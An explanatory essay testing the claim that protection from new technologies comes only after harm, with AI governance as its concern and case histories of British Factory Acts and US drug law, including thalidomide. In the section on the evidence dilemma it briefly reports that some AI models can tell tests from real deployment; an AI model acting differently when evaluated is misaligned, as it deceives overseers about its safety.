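# Can people and governments adapt to AI in time? The claim that protection comes only after harm

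## The claim, its history and how it can be tested

Many arguments about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that people and governments protect themselves from a new technology only after it has done damage, and that with AI this would be too late. The first part is about history and can be checked against the record of factories, medicines or financial markets, while the second is a forecast. Someone can accept either part without the other, though people usually present them together in public debate.

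Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave one of the plainest statements of the claim to a meeting of US state governors on 15 July 2017. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he describes how regulation normally comes about: a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years the government sets up an agency over the companies' objections. "By the time we are reactive with AI regulation it is too late," he told the governors. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported the speech the same day and highlighted the contrast central to his argument. Musk said that AI threatens civilization, whereas car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harmed some people but not society as a whole.

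Musk argued that a delay of many years is tolerable when the harm is a car crash. He did not claim that regulators had become slower or that regulation always arrives late. He said it "normally" does, and he asked the governors for an exception, which suggests he thought one was possible.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is about a century old. *Sociology and Scientism* credits the phrase "cultural lag" to the American sociologist William Ogburn, who introduced it in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn distinguished material culture (machines, factories, houses) from adaptive culture, the customs and laws by which people adjust to material things. Material culture usually changes first, and until the laws catch up, people live under rules that suited earlier conditions.

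Ogburn tried to measure one such interval, the delay before American states passed workmen's compensation laws, which pay injured workers without a lawsuit. Under the older law, a worker had to sue for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, or that he or a fellow worker had been careless. Ogburn thought this was tolerable when workers used hand tools. By his estimate, machine industry had made the old law inadequate at some point between 1850 and 1870, and the states did not correct this until about 1915. He estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 American men between 1870 and 1910.

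That number is a rough estimate, because no early accident statistics existed and Ogburn had to apply a death rate from 1913 to earlier census counts of workers. The starting date is even less certain, since it depends on a judgement about when the law *should* have changed, and anyone who dates a lag has to make a similar judgement.

Ogburn also denied that laws must always change after machines do, a qualification his successors often forget. He wrote that a society could adapt in advance, but that this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. He expected the problem to worsen, because unfinished adjustments would pile up if material change kept accelerating.

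Ogburn's remedy was for institutions to adjust faster, but a fast institution may still not know what to do. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, built his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) around that difficulty. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know what those effects will be while they can still change the technology. Early on they don't know enough, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, decades later, other technologies had come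 to depend on the car as it was. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, adds that control also becomes harder for a political reason, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and resist control.

Collingridge concluded that prediction was hopeless and that people should prefer decisions they can easily reverse. Croy objected that this still requires prediction, because flexibility costs money and a developer can't decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the likely mistakes are. He thought foresight comes in degrees. Nobody could forecast the effects of the petrol car in 1908, but forecasting those of the electric car in 1990 was much easier. This seems right, and it weakens the dilemma considerably, because people can write rules early for the part of the danger they can foresee.

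Around 2010, legal scholars began writing about the "pacing problem", the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law that governs it. An essay in The Bridge (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the example of nanotechnology in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). In discussions he had attended fifteen years earlier, some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no binding law specific to it. Marchant proposed "soft law", which consists of guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that governments and industries can adopt quickly. This is a partial answer at best, because about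 two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI that he and a colleague compiled had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

A slow response is a failure only if something bad happened while people waited, and a count of years doesn't show whether it did. In the nanotechnology example, Marchant names no injury that a statute would have prevented. If there was none, the fifteen-year delay did no harm. *The Bridge* goes further and reports that many advocates of innovation see a "pacing benefit", since slow regulators leave useful inventions alone. Its strongest example is the US government's suit to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, which dragged on until rival web browsers had done much to weaken Microsoft's dominance.

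### Three claims that need separating

The sentence "protection comes only after harm" can carry three different meanings:

- (a) protective measures never precede harm;
- (b) they usually follow it;
- (c) with AI, following it would be too late.

Call them the never claim, the usually claim and the too-late claim. Evidence that sinks one may leave the others untouched.

A single good counterexample refutes the claim that protection never comes before harm. It would have to be an anticipatory rule, one that people adopted on a forecast of harm before the harm had occurred on any scale. A rule that follows the harm it addresses is reactive. If an anticipatory rule works, the harm doesn't happen, and the result looks exactly like a false alarm, a warning that led to protective measures and later proved unfounded. Telling the two apart requires independent evidence that the danger was real,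 such as a physical measurement or what happened in a comparable place without the rule.

The claim that protection usually comes only after harm is about frequency, so no single case can refute it. A fair sample of technologies would refute it if rules made in anticipation of harm were at least as common as rules made in response to it. Such a sample is hard to get because people investigate and commemorate disasters, while prevented disasters mostly leave no record. Any list of famous cases is therefore biased towards the claim. A handful of chosen histories can show how a delay came about and whether early action was possible, but not how common such delays are.

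Scholars have claimed with too much confidence that protection usually comes only after harm. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) describes policies as "almost always post-hoc measures" and cites the aftermath of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as an example. Italy temporarily banned the chatbot over privacy concerns, and the European Union sped up negotiations on its AI Act. But the European Commission had proposed that law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Italy acted within months of the release. The example fits governments rushing to revise plans they already had at least as well as it fits governments responding only after harm.

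The too-late claim is that for AI, the response lag (*L*) will be longer than the time until the damage is both enormous and beyond repair (*T*). Both are measured from the first serious harm, or the first credible warning of it, and *L* ends when a measure reduces that harm. In Musk's version, *T* is short because the first serious harm might already be the fatal one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had earlier reached a similar worry, based on how fast machines act. Evidence against the claim would be that the first AI harms are small enough to leave time to act, and that governments do act in that time. Such evidence can make the forecast less likely but can't disprove it, because a later and more capable system might give no warning.

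The claim that protection after harm will be too late does not depend on the claim that protection never comes before harm. If both were true, people who want to act would have nothing to recommend.

### Where the time goes

A response lag has three parts. Recognition lag is the time needed to notice the problem, decision lag is the time needed to agree on a measure, and implementation lag is the time needed to put it into effect.

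Ogburn's dates for compensation law allow a rough division of the delay after 1870: about fifteen years to notice the problem, twenty-five to decide on a remedy and perhaps ten to carry it out. At least some legislators had noticed by 1885, when Alabama softened the old negligence rules in favour of injured workers, on the model of a British act of 1880. New York did not pass a general compensation act until 1910, and courts then struck it down as unconstitutional, so implementation took longer too. Five states had compensation acts in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them ten years later. The boundaries between these stages are debatable, since a statute in Alabama doesn't prove that people in other states were paying attention. But Germany and Austria had passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain and France in the 1890s. For much of the delay, Americans could see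 a working remedy abroad and had not agreed to use it, so better accident statistics alone would not have closed the gap.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay differently, into three lags. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, and Liu is mainly concerned with their effect on work. The observational lag is the time until the spread of these machines, and their effect on particular tasks, becomes reliably visible. The institutional lag lasts from a verified signal until a substantive response, which Liu limits to a changed legal obligation, a formal review, a funded programme or material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. The distributive lag lasts from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected.

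Observational lag is close to recognition lag, and institutional lag is close to decision lag. Distributive lag has no exact counterpart. It starts when wages or hours suffer, which may be well before anyone has decided anything, so it can overlap with the other two. Liu's lags therefore don't add up to a total delay, as recognition, decision and implementation lags do. His scheme better captures gaps in coverage, since a government could respond promptly to everything it sees and still miss most of what is happening. Official statistics, for example, count industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers but don't record which tasks the robots took over. A warehouse may automate its internal transport while every worker keeps the same job title.

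Liu proposes taking part of the decision in advance. For example, a review might start automatically if, within a year, the operating hours of autonomous systems rose by more than 20% while human hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. He says that these thresholds are illustrative and unvalidated, and that data on the newer general-purpose robots remain thin. His paper is an argument about what could go wrong, and it doesn't measure a lag that has already occurred.

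### The evidence dilemma

With AI, the problem may be unusually hard to notice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) organise the second *International AI Safety Report* around this difficulty. The report is a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act early, they may bring in ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

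The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the danger of waiting is different. Collingridge feared that the technology would become too entrenched to change, whereas the evidence dilemma concerns people who are hurt before anyone is sure of the risk. It also includes the worry that ineffective laws will become entrenched.

The evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can now distinguish a test from actual deployment. Developers keep private much of what they know about what went into training and what went wrong during it. Competition also discourages caution, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

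Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is rules that impose extra safety duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds to a question, so a model can become more capable without coming any closer to the threshold. Even a rule that arrives on schedule may therefore measure the wrong thing, and policymakers then have to recognize the problem all over again.

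### What to ask of each case

Anyone who wants to test the claims against a historical case needs answers to five questions:

1. When did the first credible warning come?
2. When did the first serious harm occur?
3. When did the first effective rule take hold?
4. What did people lose in between?
5. Could anyone undo the loss?

After almost any disaster, somebody can find a person who predicted it, so a warning should count only if people at the time had good reason to believe it. Similarly, a rule should count only if it was effective. New York's act of 1910 protected no one once the courts had struck it down.

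The losses are the hardest to establish, because they depend on what an earlier rule would have prevented. Earlier compensation laws would not have prevented all 300,000 deaths in Ogburn's figure. He cited data from a group of iron and steel plants where the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as compensation laws spread, but he noted that the laws were not the only cause.

The last question bears most directly on AI. A government can in principle repay lost wages, but it can't bring back the dead. Some decisions about AI can't be reversed either. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them.

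## British factories, 1780–1850: wages and labour law

Britain was the first country to industrialise, so its Parliament had no foreign factory laws to copy. From the 1770s machines took over cotton spinning and, a generation later, weaving, and both trades moved from cottages into factories. Wages lagged behind output for decades, and laws on who could work in the factories and for how long also took decades to develop.

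### Engels' pause

In 1845 the German socialist Friedrich Engels described English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' pause* (2009). Allen reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (the wage adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker grew by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

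Nobody measured either quantity at the time, so Allen assembled them from later estimates. For national output he relied mainly on estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, which covered only 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860, and he interpolated the years between. For wages he started from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which estimated the average earnings of manual workers and the prices they paid. Allen raised these earnings by 14% to include salaried and self-employed people. Because he used the same percentage throughout, this did not affect the growth rate.

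Allen explains the gap by a shortage of capital. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of national income, so wages lag behind output when that share falls. In his figures, it fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. The new technology required capital for mills and machines, and the growing towns required it for houses and streets. Employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. Allen put the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so when labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, employers increased capital per worker by only about 2%. Capital was therefore scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%.

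The same profits eventually ended the pause. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landowners about a seventh. Investment grew with profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. The model doesn't include unions or Parliament, so in this account the pause ended without anyone intending it.

Allen fitted the model only to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduced the timing of the turn between those years. This supports the model but doesn't rule out other causes, such as the Napoleonic Wars or the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846. When Allen ran the model without Britain's population growth, the pause disappeared. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also attributes the pause to rapid population growth. But the population grew just as fast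 after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

### When did wages rise?

Economic historians agree that the industrial revolution eventually made workers better off, but they disagree about when. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson made the most influential case for optimism in 1983. According to UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016), they found that real wages stagnated for a long time and then nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850.

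Gregory Clark is another optimist. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he tracked building workers' wages over eight centuries and found no trend before 1800. He later argued that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than capitalists did.

Much of the dispute is about prices. Allen attributes Clark's higher estimate of wage growth to a new index of consumer prices, and in *Pessimism preserved* (2007) he built another from the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's. The result was much closer to Feinstein's. The wage data are also uncertain, because historians who start from a day's pay have to guess how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that earlier estimates had understated incomes during the industrial revolution.

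Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, rechecked the comparison because economists worried about AI and jobs had begun to cite it. He found that Allen's method should have given 39% for output per worker between 1780 and 1840, rather than 46%. For the real wage the estimates run as follows:

| Wage series | Rise in real wage, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
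| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Depending on the series, then, wages rose less than half as much as output or slightly more.

Crafts also denies that labour's share of income fell. Exported manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, so employers had to sell more and more cloth to pay a wage that bought the same amount of food. When Crafts adjusts both wages and output for the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share rises slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44%. Profits still took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts's method seems right for calculating shares, since it uses the same prices for wages and output, but workers' living standards depended on what their wages would buy.

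His better argument for calling the outcome good is that real wages rose despite rapid population growth. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without a fall in wages. The old relationship between population and pay implied that real wages would fall by about 25%, but they rose by about 12%.

### The weavers and the Luddites

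Some workers did far worse than these averages. Machine spinning at first created work for hand-loom weavers by supplying them with cheap yarn, and they prospered from about 1780 to 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. They emphasise the power loom, but weaving remained mostly a cottage trade until about 1820, so the loom probably wasn't the only cause. Weaving was also easy to learn, and thousands of people had crowded into it.

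Displaced spinners had soon found other work, which misled people about what would happen to weavers. Many economists expected displaced workers to find new jobs every time. In 1819 David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers. He reversed this view in print in 1821, after weavers' wages had collapsed.

Some textile workers, known as Luddites, had responded by breaking machines. Their attacks began in the English Midlands in 1811, mainly on knitting machines called stocking frames. Parliament first responded by protecting the machines. In March 1812 it made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death, and the government sent troops into the affected districts.

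Parliament could therefore act within about a year when it wanted to. How quickly it acted depended on who was harmed and whether they could get Parliament to treat the harm as urgent. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of adult men could vote, and as Acemoglu and Johnson stress, workers also had no legal right to bargain collectively. An owner whose frame had been smashed could appeal to existing property laws, but a weaver whose income had halved had no such claim. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

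Parliament may still have been right to let mechanisation continue, since it later helped make workers richer, but the people who bore the losses had almost no say in the process. Their lack of the vote doesn't fully explain how Parliament treated them. The Reform Act of 1832 gave factory owners more political weight and left most workers without a vote, yet Parliament passed a serious factory law the following year. Acemoglu and Johnson note that factory owners were in more direct conflict with workers than the aristocracy was. This probably helped the law pass, because landowners could support shorter factory hours without paying for them.

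### Five Factory Acts

Child labour was much older than factories, but the early mills used it in a new way. Carolyn Tuttle, an economic historian at Lake Forest College, cites an estimate that around 1784 a third of the workers in country mills were pauper apprentices. These were children from orphanages and workhouses who received food, clothing and lodging but no wages. Parliament legislated first for these apprentices and then gradually for others.

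| Act | Who it covered | What it prohibited | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | More than 12 hours' work a day; night work | Volunteer visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | Work under age 9; more than 12 hours a day under 16 | Local magistrates, if someone complained |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | Work under 9; more than 9 hours a day at ages 9–12, or 12 hours at 13–17; night work | Four paid government inspectors |
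| 1844 | The same groups, and women | Work under 8; more than 6½ hours on a normal day at ages 8–12; more than 12 hours for women | The inspectors |
| 1847 | Women, and young people aged 13–17 | More than 10 hours a day | The inspectors |

The first two Acts failed mainly because no one was employed to enforce them. The 1802 Act relied on visitors, a local magistrate and a clergyman, who were unpaid and had little reason to quarrel with the largest employer in the area. Under the 1819 Act, a case required a complaint, and a family that complained could lose its income.

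The 1802 Act also protected only apprentices, and mills came to rely on them less. Water-powered mills took in apprentices because they stood by remote rivers and had trouble finding workers. Once steam engines allowed owners to build in towns, they could hire the children of poor families there, whom the Act did not protect. Even strict enforcement would therefore have missed more and more of the children working in mills.

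The inspectors appointed under the 1833 Act could enter any mill it covered, and the central government paid them, so they did not depend on the owners' goodwill. But there were only four of them for the whole country. They also had trouble proving a child's age, because England did not begin civil registration of births until 1837, and they had to accept certificates from surgeons who judged by appearance. The child-labour rules would have cost employers most in silk mills, which had the highest proportion of children, but the Act exempted those mills from most of the rules.

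Under the 1844 Act children became "half-timers". *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) explains that a child aged 8 to 12 could work six and a half hours a day if the child also spent three hours at school, or ten hours on three alternate days a week with five hours of school on the days between. This shortened the working day considerably, but the Act also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight.

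After 1847 some owners got round the ten-hour limit by putting women and young people on staggered shifts, which made it very hard for inspectors to tell how long each had worked. In 1850 a court ruled that this was legal. Parliament closed the loophole the same year by fixing the hours between which women and young people could work, but in return it let owners work them an extra half hour a day.

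### Did the law end child labour?

Clark Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, challenged the older view that the law had rescued the children. As You and Tertzakian summarise his position, child labour was already declining from the beginning of the nineteenth century, mainly because adult wages rose and the technology matured. Fines were small and enforcement was lax, so the Acts amounted to a low tax on employing children. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also finds that the share of children in cotton mills fell significantly before any effective law existed. In his view, the first factories hired mostly children because adults without factory experience were not very productive. The supply of experienced adults then grew with the industry.

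The best evidence that the law mattered comes from the inspectors' own returns. Tuttle reports the percentage of textile workers under 13 that the historian S. J. Chapman calculated from them in 1904:

| Year | Workers under 13 |
|---|---|
| 1835 | 13.4% |
| 1838 | 4.7% |
| 1850 | 4.6% |
| 1869 | 10.4% |

Children's share of the workforce fell by about two-thirds in three years, too suddenly for gradual economic change to be a good explanation. Nardinelli himself notes that inspectors began to enforce the 1833 Act only after the 1835 count. He also points out that steam-powered mills employed proportionally fewer children than water-powered ones, but children were still 11% of the workforce in Manchester, so a switch to steam alone would not have brought the national share below 5%.

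Some of the recorded drop in child labour may not be real. Nardinelli argues that before the law, owners had no reason to hide children from investigators, since Parliament would hesitate to restrict labour that the industry depended on. Once inspectors could prosecute, owners had a reason to hide underage workers or falsely certify them as 13.

Research by You and Tertzakian shows how unreliable census counts of child factory workers can be. They took age certificates and school attendance records from two large cotton businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt Mills in Derbyshire, and looked for the same children in the 1851 census, which had under-reported children's factory work by a third. They conclude that neither new technology nor the early Factory Acts reduced this work quickly or effectively, which is a difficulty both for those who credit technology with the decline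 and for those who credit legislation. Both firms were unusually large, so their records can't settle what happened elsewhere, though their size matters less for judging the census's accuracy than it would for estimating the number of children per mill.

Jane Humphries disagrees with Nardinelli more fundamentally. She used working-class autobiographies to argue that child labour intensified in the central decades of the industrial revolution, and found that the average age at which children started work fell below ten. In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), she also questions whether a model of individuals making sensible market choices can describe how small children ended up in such workplaces.

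The later figures suggest that the Acts regulated child labour without ending it. The share of under-13s more than doubled between 1850 and 1869, even with inspectors at work, because half-time work was legal from the age of eight. The main benefit was shorter hours, which these figures don't measure. A ten-year-old in a mill that obeyed the law now worked about half as long as the 1819 Act had allowed. The number of under-15s in textiles fell from about 198,000 in 1871 to 141,500 in 1881, the decade in which Parliament raised the minimum age and made schooling compulsory. Higher family incomes may have contributed as much to this fall as the law did.

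Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802 but took 31 years to pass one with paid inspectors, in 1833, and the inspectors began to enforce it in 1835 at the earliest. Little of this delay was recognition lag, because Parliament had acknowledged the problem in the first Act. Most of it was decision lag, the time Parliament took to agree to pay someone to check that factories complied.

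## American drug law, 1937–1962: rules passed after deaths

Britain's first factory laws failed because they provided no paid inspectors. In the 1930s the United States had inspectors for medicines, at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they had little law to enforce. A 1906 act prohibited adulterated and mislabelled drugs but didn't require manufacturers to test drugs for safety, so a company could legally sell a poisonous medicine under an accurate label. A false promise of a cure was illegal only if the government could show fraud. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that some diabetics took instead of insulin, was acquitted because the government couldn't show it.

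### Five years in Congress

Officials knew the law was inadequate well before the disaster that made it notorious. In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace it. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the new bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted he had not read all of it beforehand. FDA staff could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so they assembled an exhibition of useless and dangerous remedies, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors".

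The bill then spent five years in Congress. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft it, explains why in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The food, drug and cosmetic industries had businesses in every congressional district, while consumers were hard to organise. Newspapers feared for their advertising revenue and barely reported the bill. The New York Times put it on the front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

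Much of the fighting over the bill had little to do with dangerous drugs. Apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on insecticide residues. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep control of advertising. Both houses had passed versions of the bill by June 1936, but it failed that month in a House vote of 190 to 70 over the control of advertising. The Senate passed it again in March 1937, but by the autumn the House had not acted.

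### The elixir

Sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to work against bacterial infections, was safe enough as a tablet or powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was 72% diethylene glycol and 10% sulfanilamide (Global Health NOW, *Elixir Sulfanilamide*), with some water and raspberry flavouring. The company checked its taste, look and smell, and sent out the first shipments in early September.

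Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure, as a few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have shown. Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October. The FDA heard of them three days later and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons distributed. The rest killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

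The FDA could seize the drug only because it was misbranded. "Elixir" meant a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to take it off the shelves. Samuel Massengill, the owner, pleaded guilty to mislabelling and paid a fine of $16,800. TIME's *Medicine* (1938) reported that the victims' relatives had collected more than $150,000 in civil suits by October 1938.

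Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, just over eight months after the FDA learned of the elixir deaths. That lag is short, but the elixir was not the first drug to do serious harm. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol, which had been on sale for some years, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. The lag was five years if measured from the first bill, and would be longer if measured from the first deaths caused by such drugs.

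### What the deaths changed

The deaths may have affected the law's timing less than people suppose. In the usual account, a good bill was stuck in Congress until the deaths got it through, and FDA historians agree that the public outcry propelled it. But Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass.

The deaths had more effect on the bill's content. Cavers thought the poisoning could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, which would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but only once it was on sale. The drafters in 1933 had deliberately left the FDA to police drugs after the event, and Cavers believed Congress would not have accepted a licensing system. After the deaths, Copeland proposed that nobody could sell a new drug across state lines unless the government had found it not to be unsafe. The Senate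 passed this without debate, and Congress added a version of it to the larger bill. The deaths ended only the argument about untested drugs, and the apple growers kept fighting over insecticide until June 1938.

The final law required a manufacturer to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and by 1957 Germans could buy it without a prescription. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The drug interfered with foetal development, and some children were born without arms or legs. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies, according to Global Health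 NOW. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late 1961.

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application with the chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama. They found that much of the evidence consisted of testimonials from doctors. On 10 November, as the 60-day review period ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she objected that the animal and human studies were unfinished and that nobody had looked at long-term safety. Her letter restarted the 60-day period, and she restarted it several more times by asking for further evidence.

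Warsh (2018) reports that Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses and that one of its executives pressed Kelsey with calls, letters and visits. In December 1960 a medical journal published reports that the drug caused painful nerve damage, which gave her another reason to delay approval. Merrell withdrew the application after the birth defects became known.

The 1938 law put the burden of proof on the seller, so Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by finding that Merrell had not shown it to be safe. She did not have to predict the birth defects. Such a rule partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, because it can work while a technology's effects are still unknown. It also mattered that Congress had made the rule general, since a ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have addressed the 1937 disaster just as directly but would not have stopped thalidomide.

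Twenty-two years after Congress passed the 1938 law, it protected Americans from a harm that had not yet reached them. Without it, the outcome would have been roughly what happened in West Germany. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that protection never comes before harm, although Congress passed the law only after earlier deaths.

The protection also had a large gap, because manufacturers could give drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that a drug was experimental. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that American doctors received over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

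Luck also played a part. Thalidomide was the second application Kelsey had received, so she had no backlog. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she remembered at least one drug reaching the market because the 60 days had passed. A busier or more compliant reviewer could have let thalidomide through under the same law.

### The amendments of 1962

Congress tightened the law in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Once again, a reform was already under way. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Thalidomide had little to do with this, since it worked well enough as a sedative and the FDA had kept it off the market under the existing law. But Kefauver still lacked the votes after three years of hearings, and he got them because thalidomide had caused birth defects in ten American babies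 and thousands abroad.

The amendments made three main changes. Manufacturers had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The 60-day rule was abolished, so a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond. Companies also needed the FDA's permission and the subjects' consent before testing a drug on people. Only this last change dealt directly with how American women had come to take thalidomide.

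In both 1938 and 1962, people had identified a problem and were working on a law when a disaster overcame the opposition. The political scientist John Kingdon later called this kind of opportunity a policy window. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the pattern as a "tragedy narrative" and calls it commonplace among scholars of regulation. The preparation shortened the decision lag, since Congress did not have to start from nothing. But the disasters also influenced what went into the laws, and the most important clause of the 1938 law was not in the pending bill.

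This depends on the first disaster being small enough to learn from. The elixir killed 105 people, but inspectors recovered almost all of it before it killed many more. It also depends on the next danger arising in the same way as the last, in this case from a company asking to sell a new drug.

### The drug lag

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is that it kept good drugs from patients. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted how many new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) reached the American market. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

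The number of new drugs introduced each year had already been falling before the law passed, so Peltzman built a model from earlier data, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model accounted for the earlier fall and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the amendments. Compliance had certainly become more burdensome. Seidman quotes a company whose application for one drug in 1958 ran to 430 pages and whose application for another in 1968 ran to about 72,000.

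Fewer new drugs would be a good thing if the missing ones were useless, which Peltzman tested by looking at sales. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug should have fallen once doctors had some experience of it. They barely fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated the benefits lost from missing drugs at $300–400 million a year and the cost of weaker price competition at another $50 million. The savings on ineffective drugs were at most $100–150 million, and probably less than half that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on Americans' drug spending.

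One of Peltzman's own checks is less favourable to this conclusion. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he counted the new drugs that seemed ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. He found 16 among 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62, but 9 among 94 introduced in 1964–70. The law was meant to reduce the share of such drugs, and it fell by half. Peltzman gave this little weight because a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, and because the money wasted on these drugs was small compared with the value of the other new drugs.

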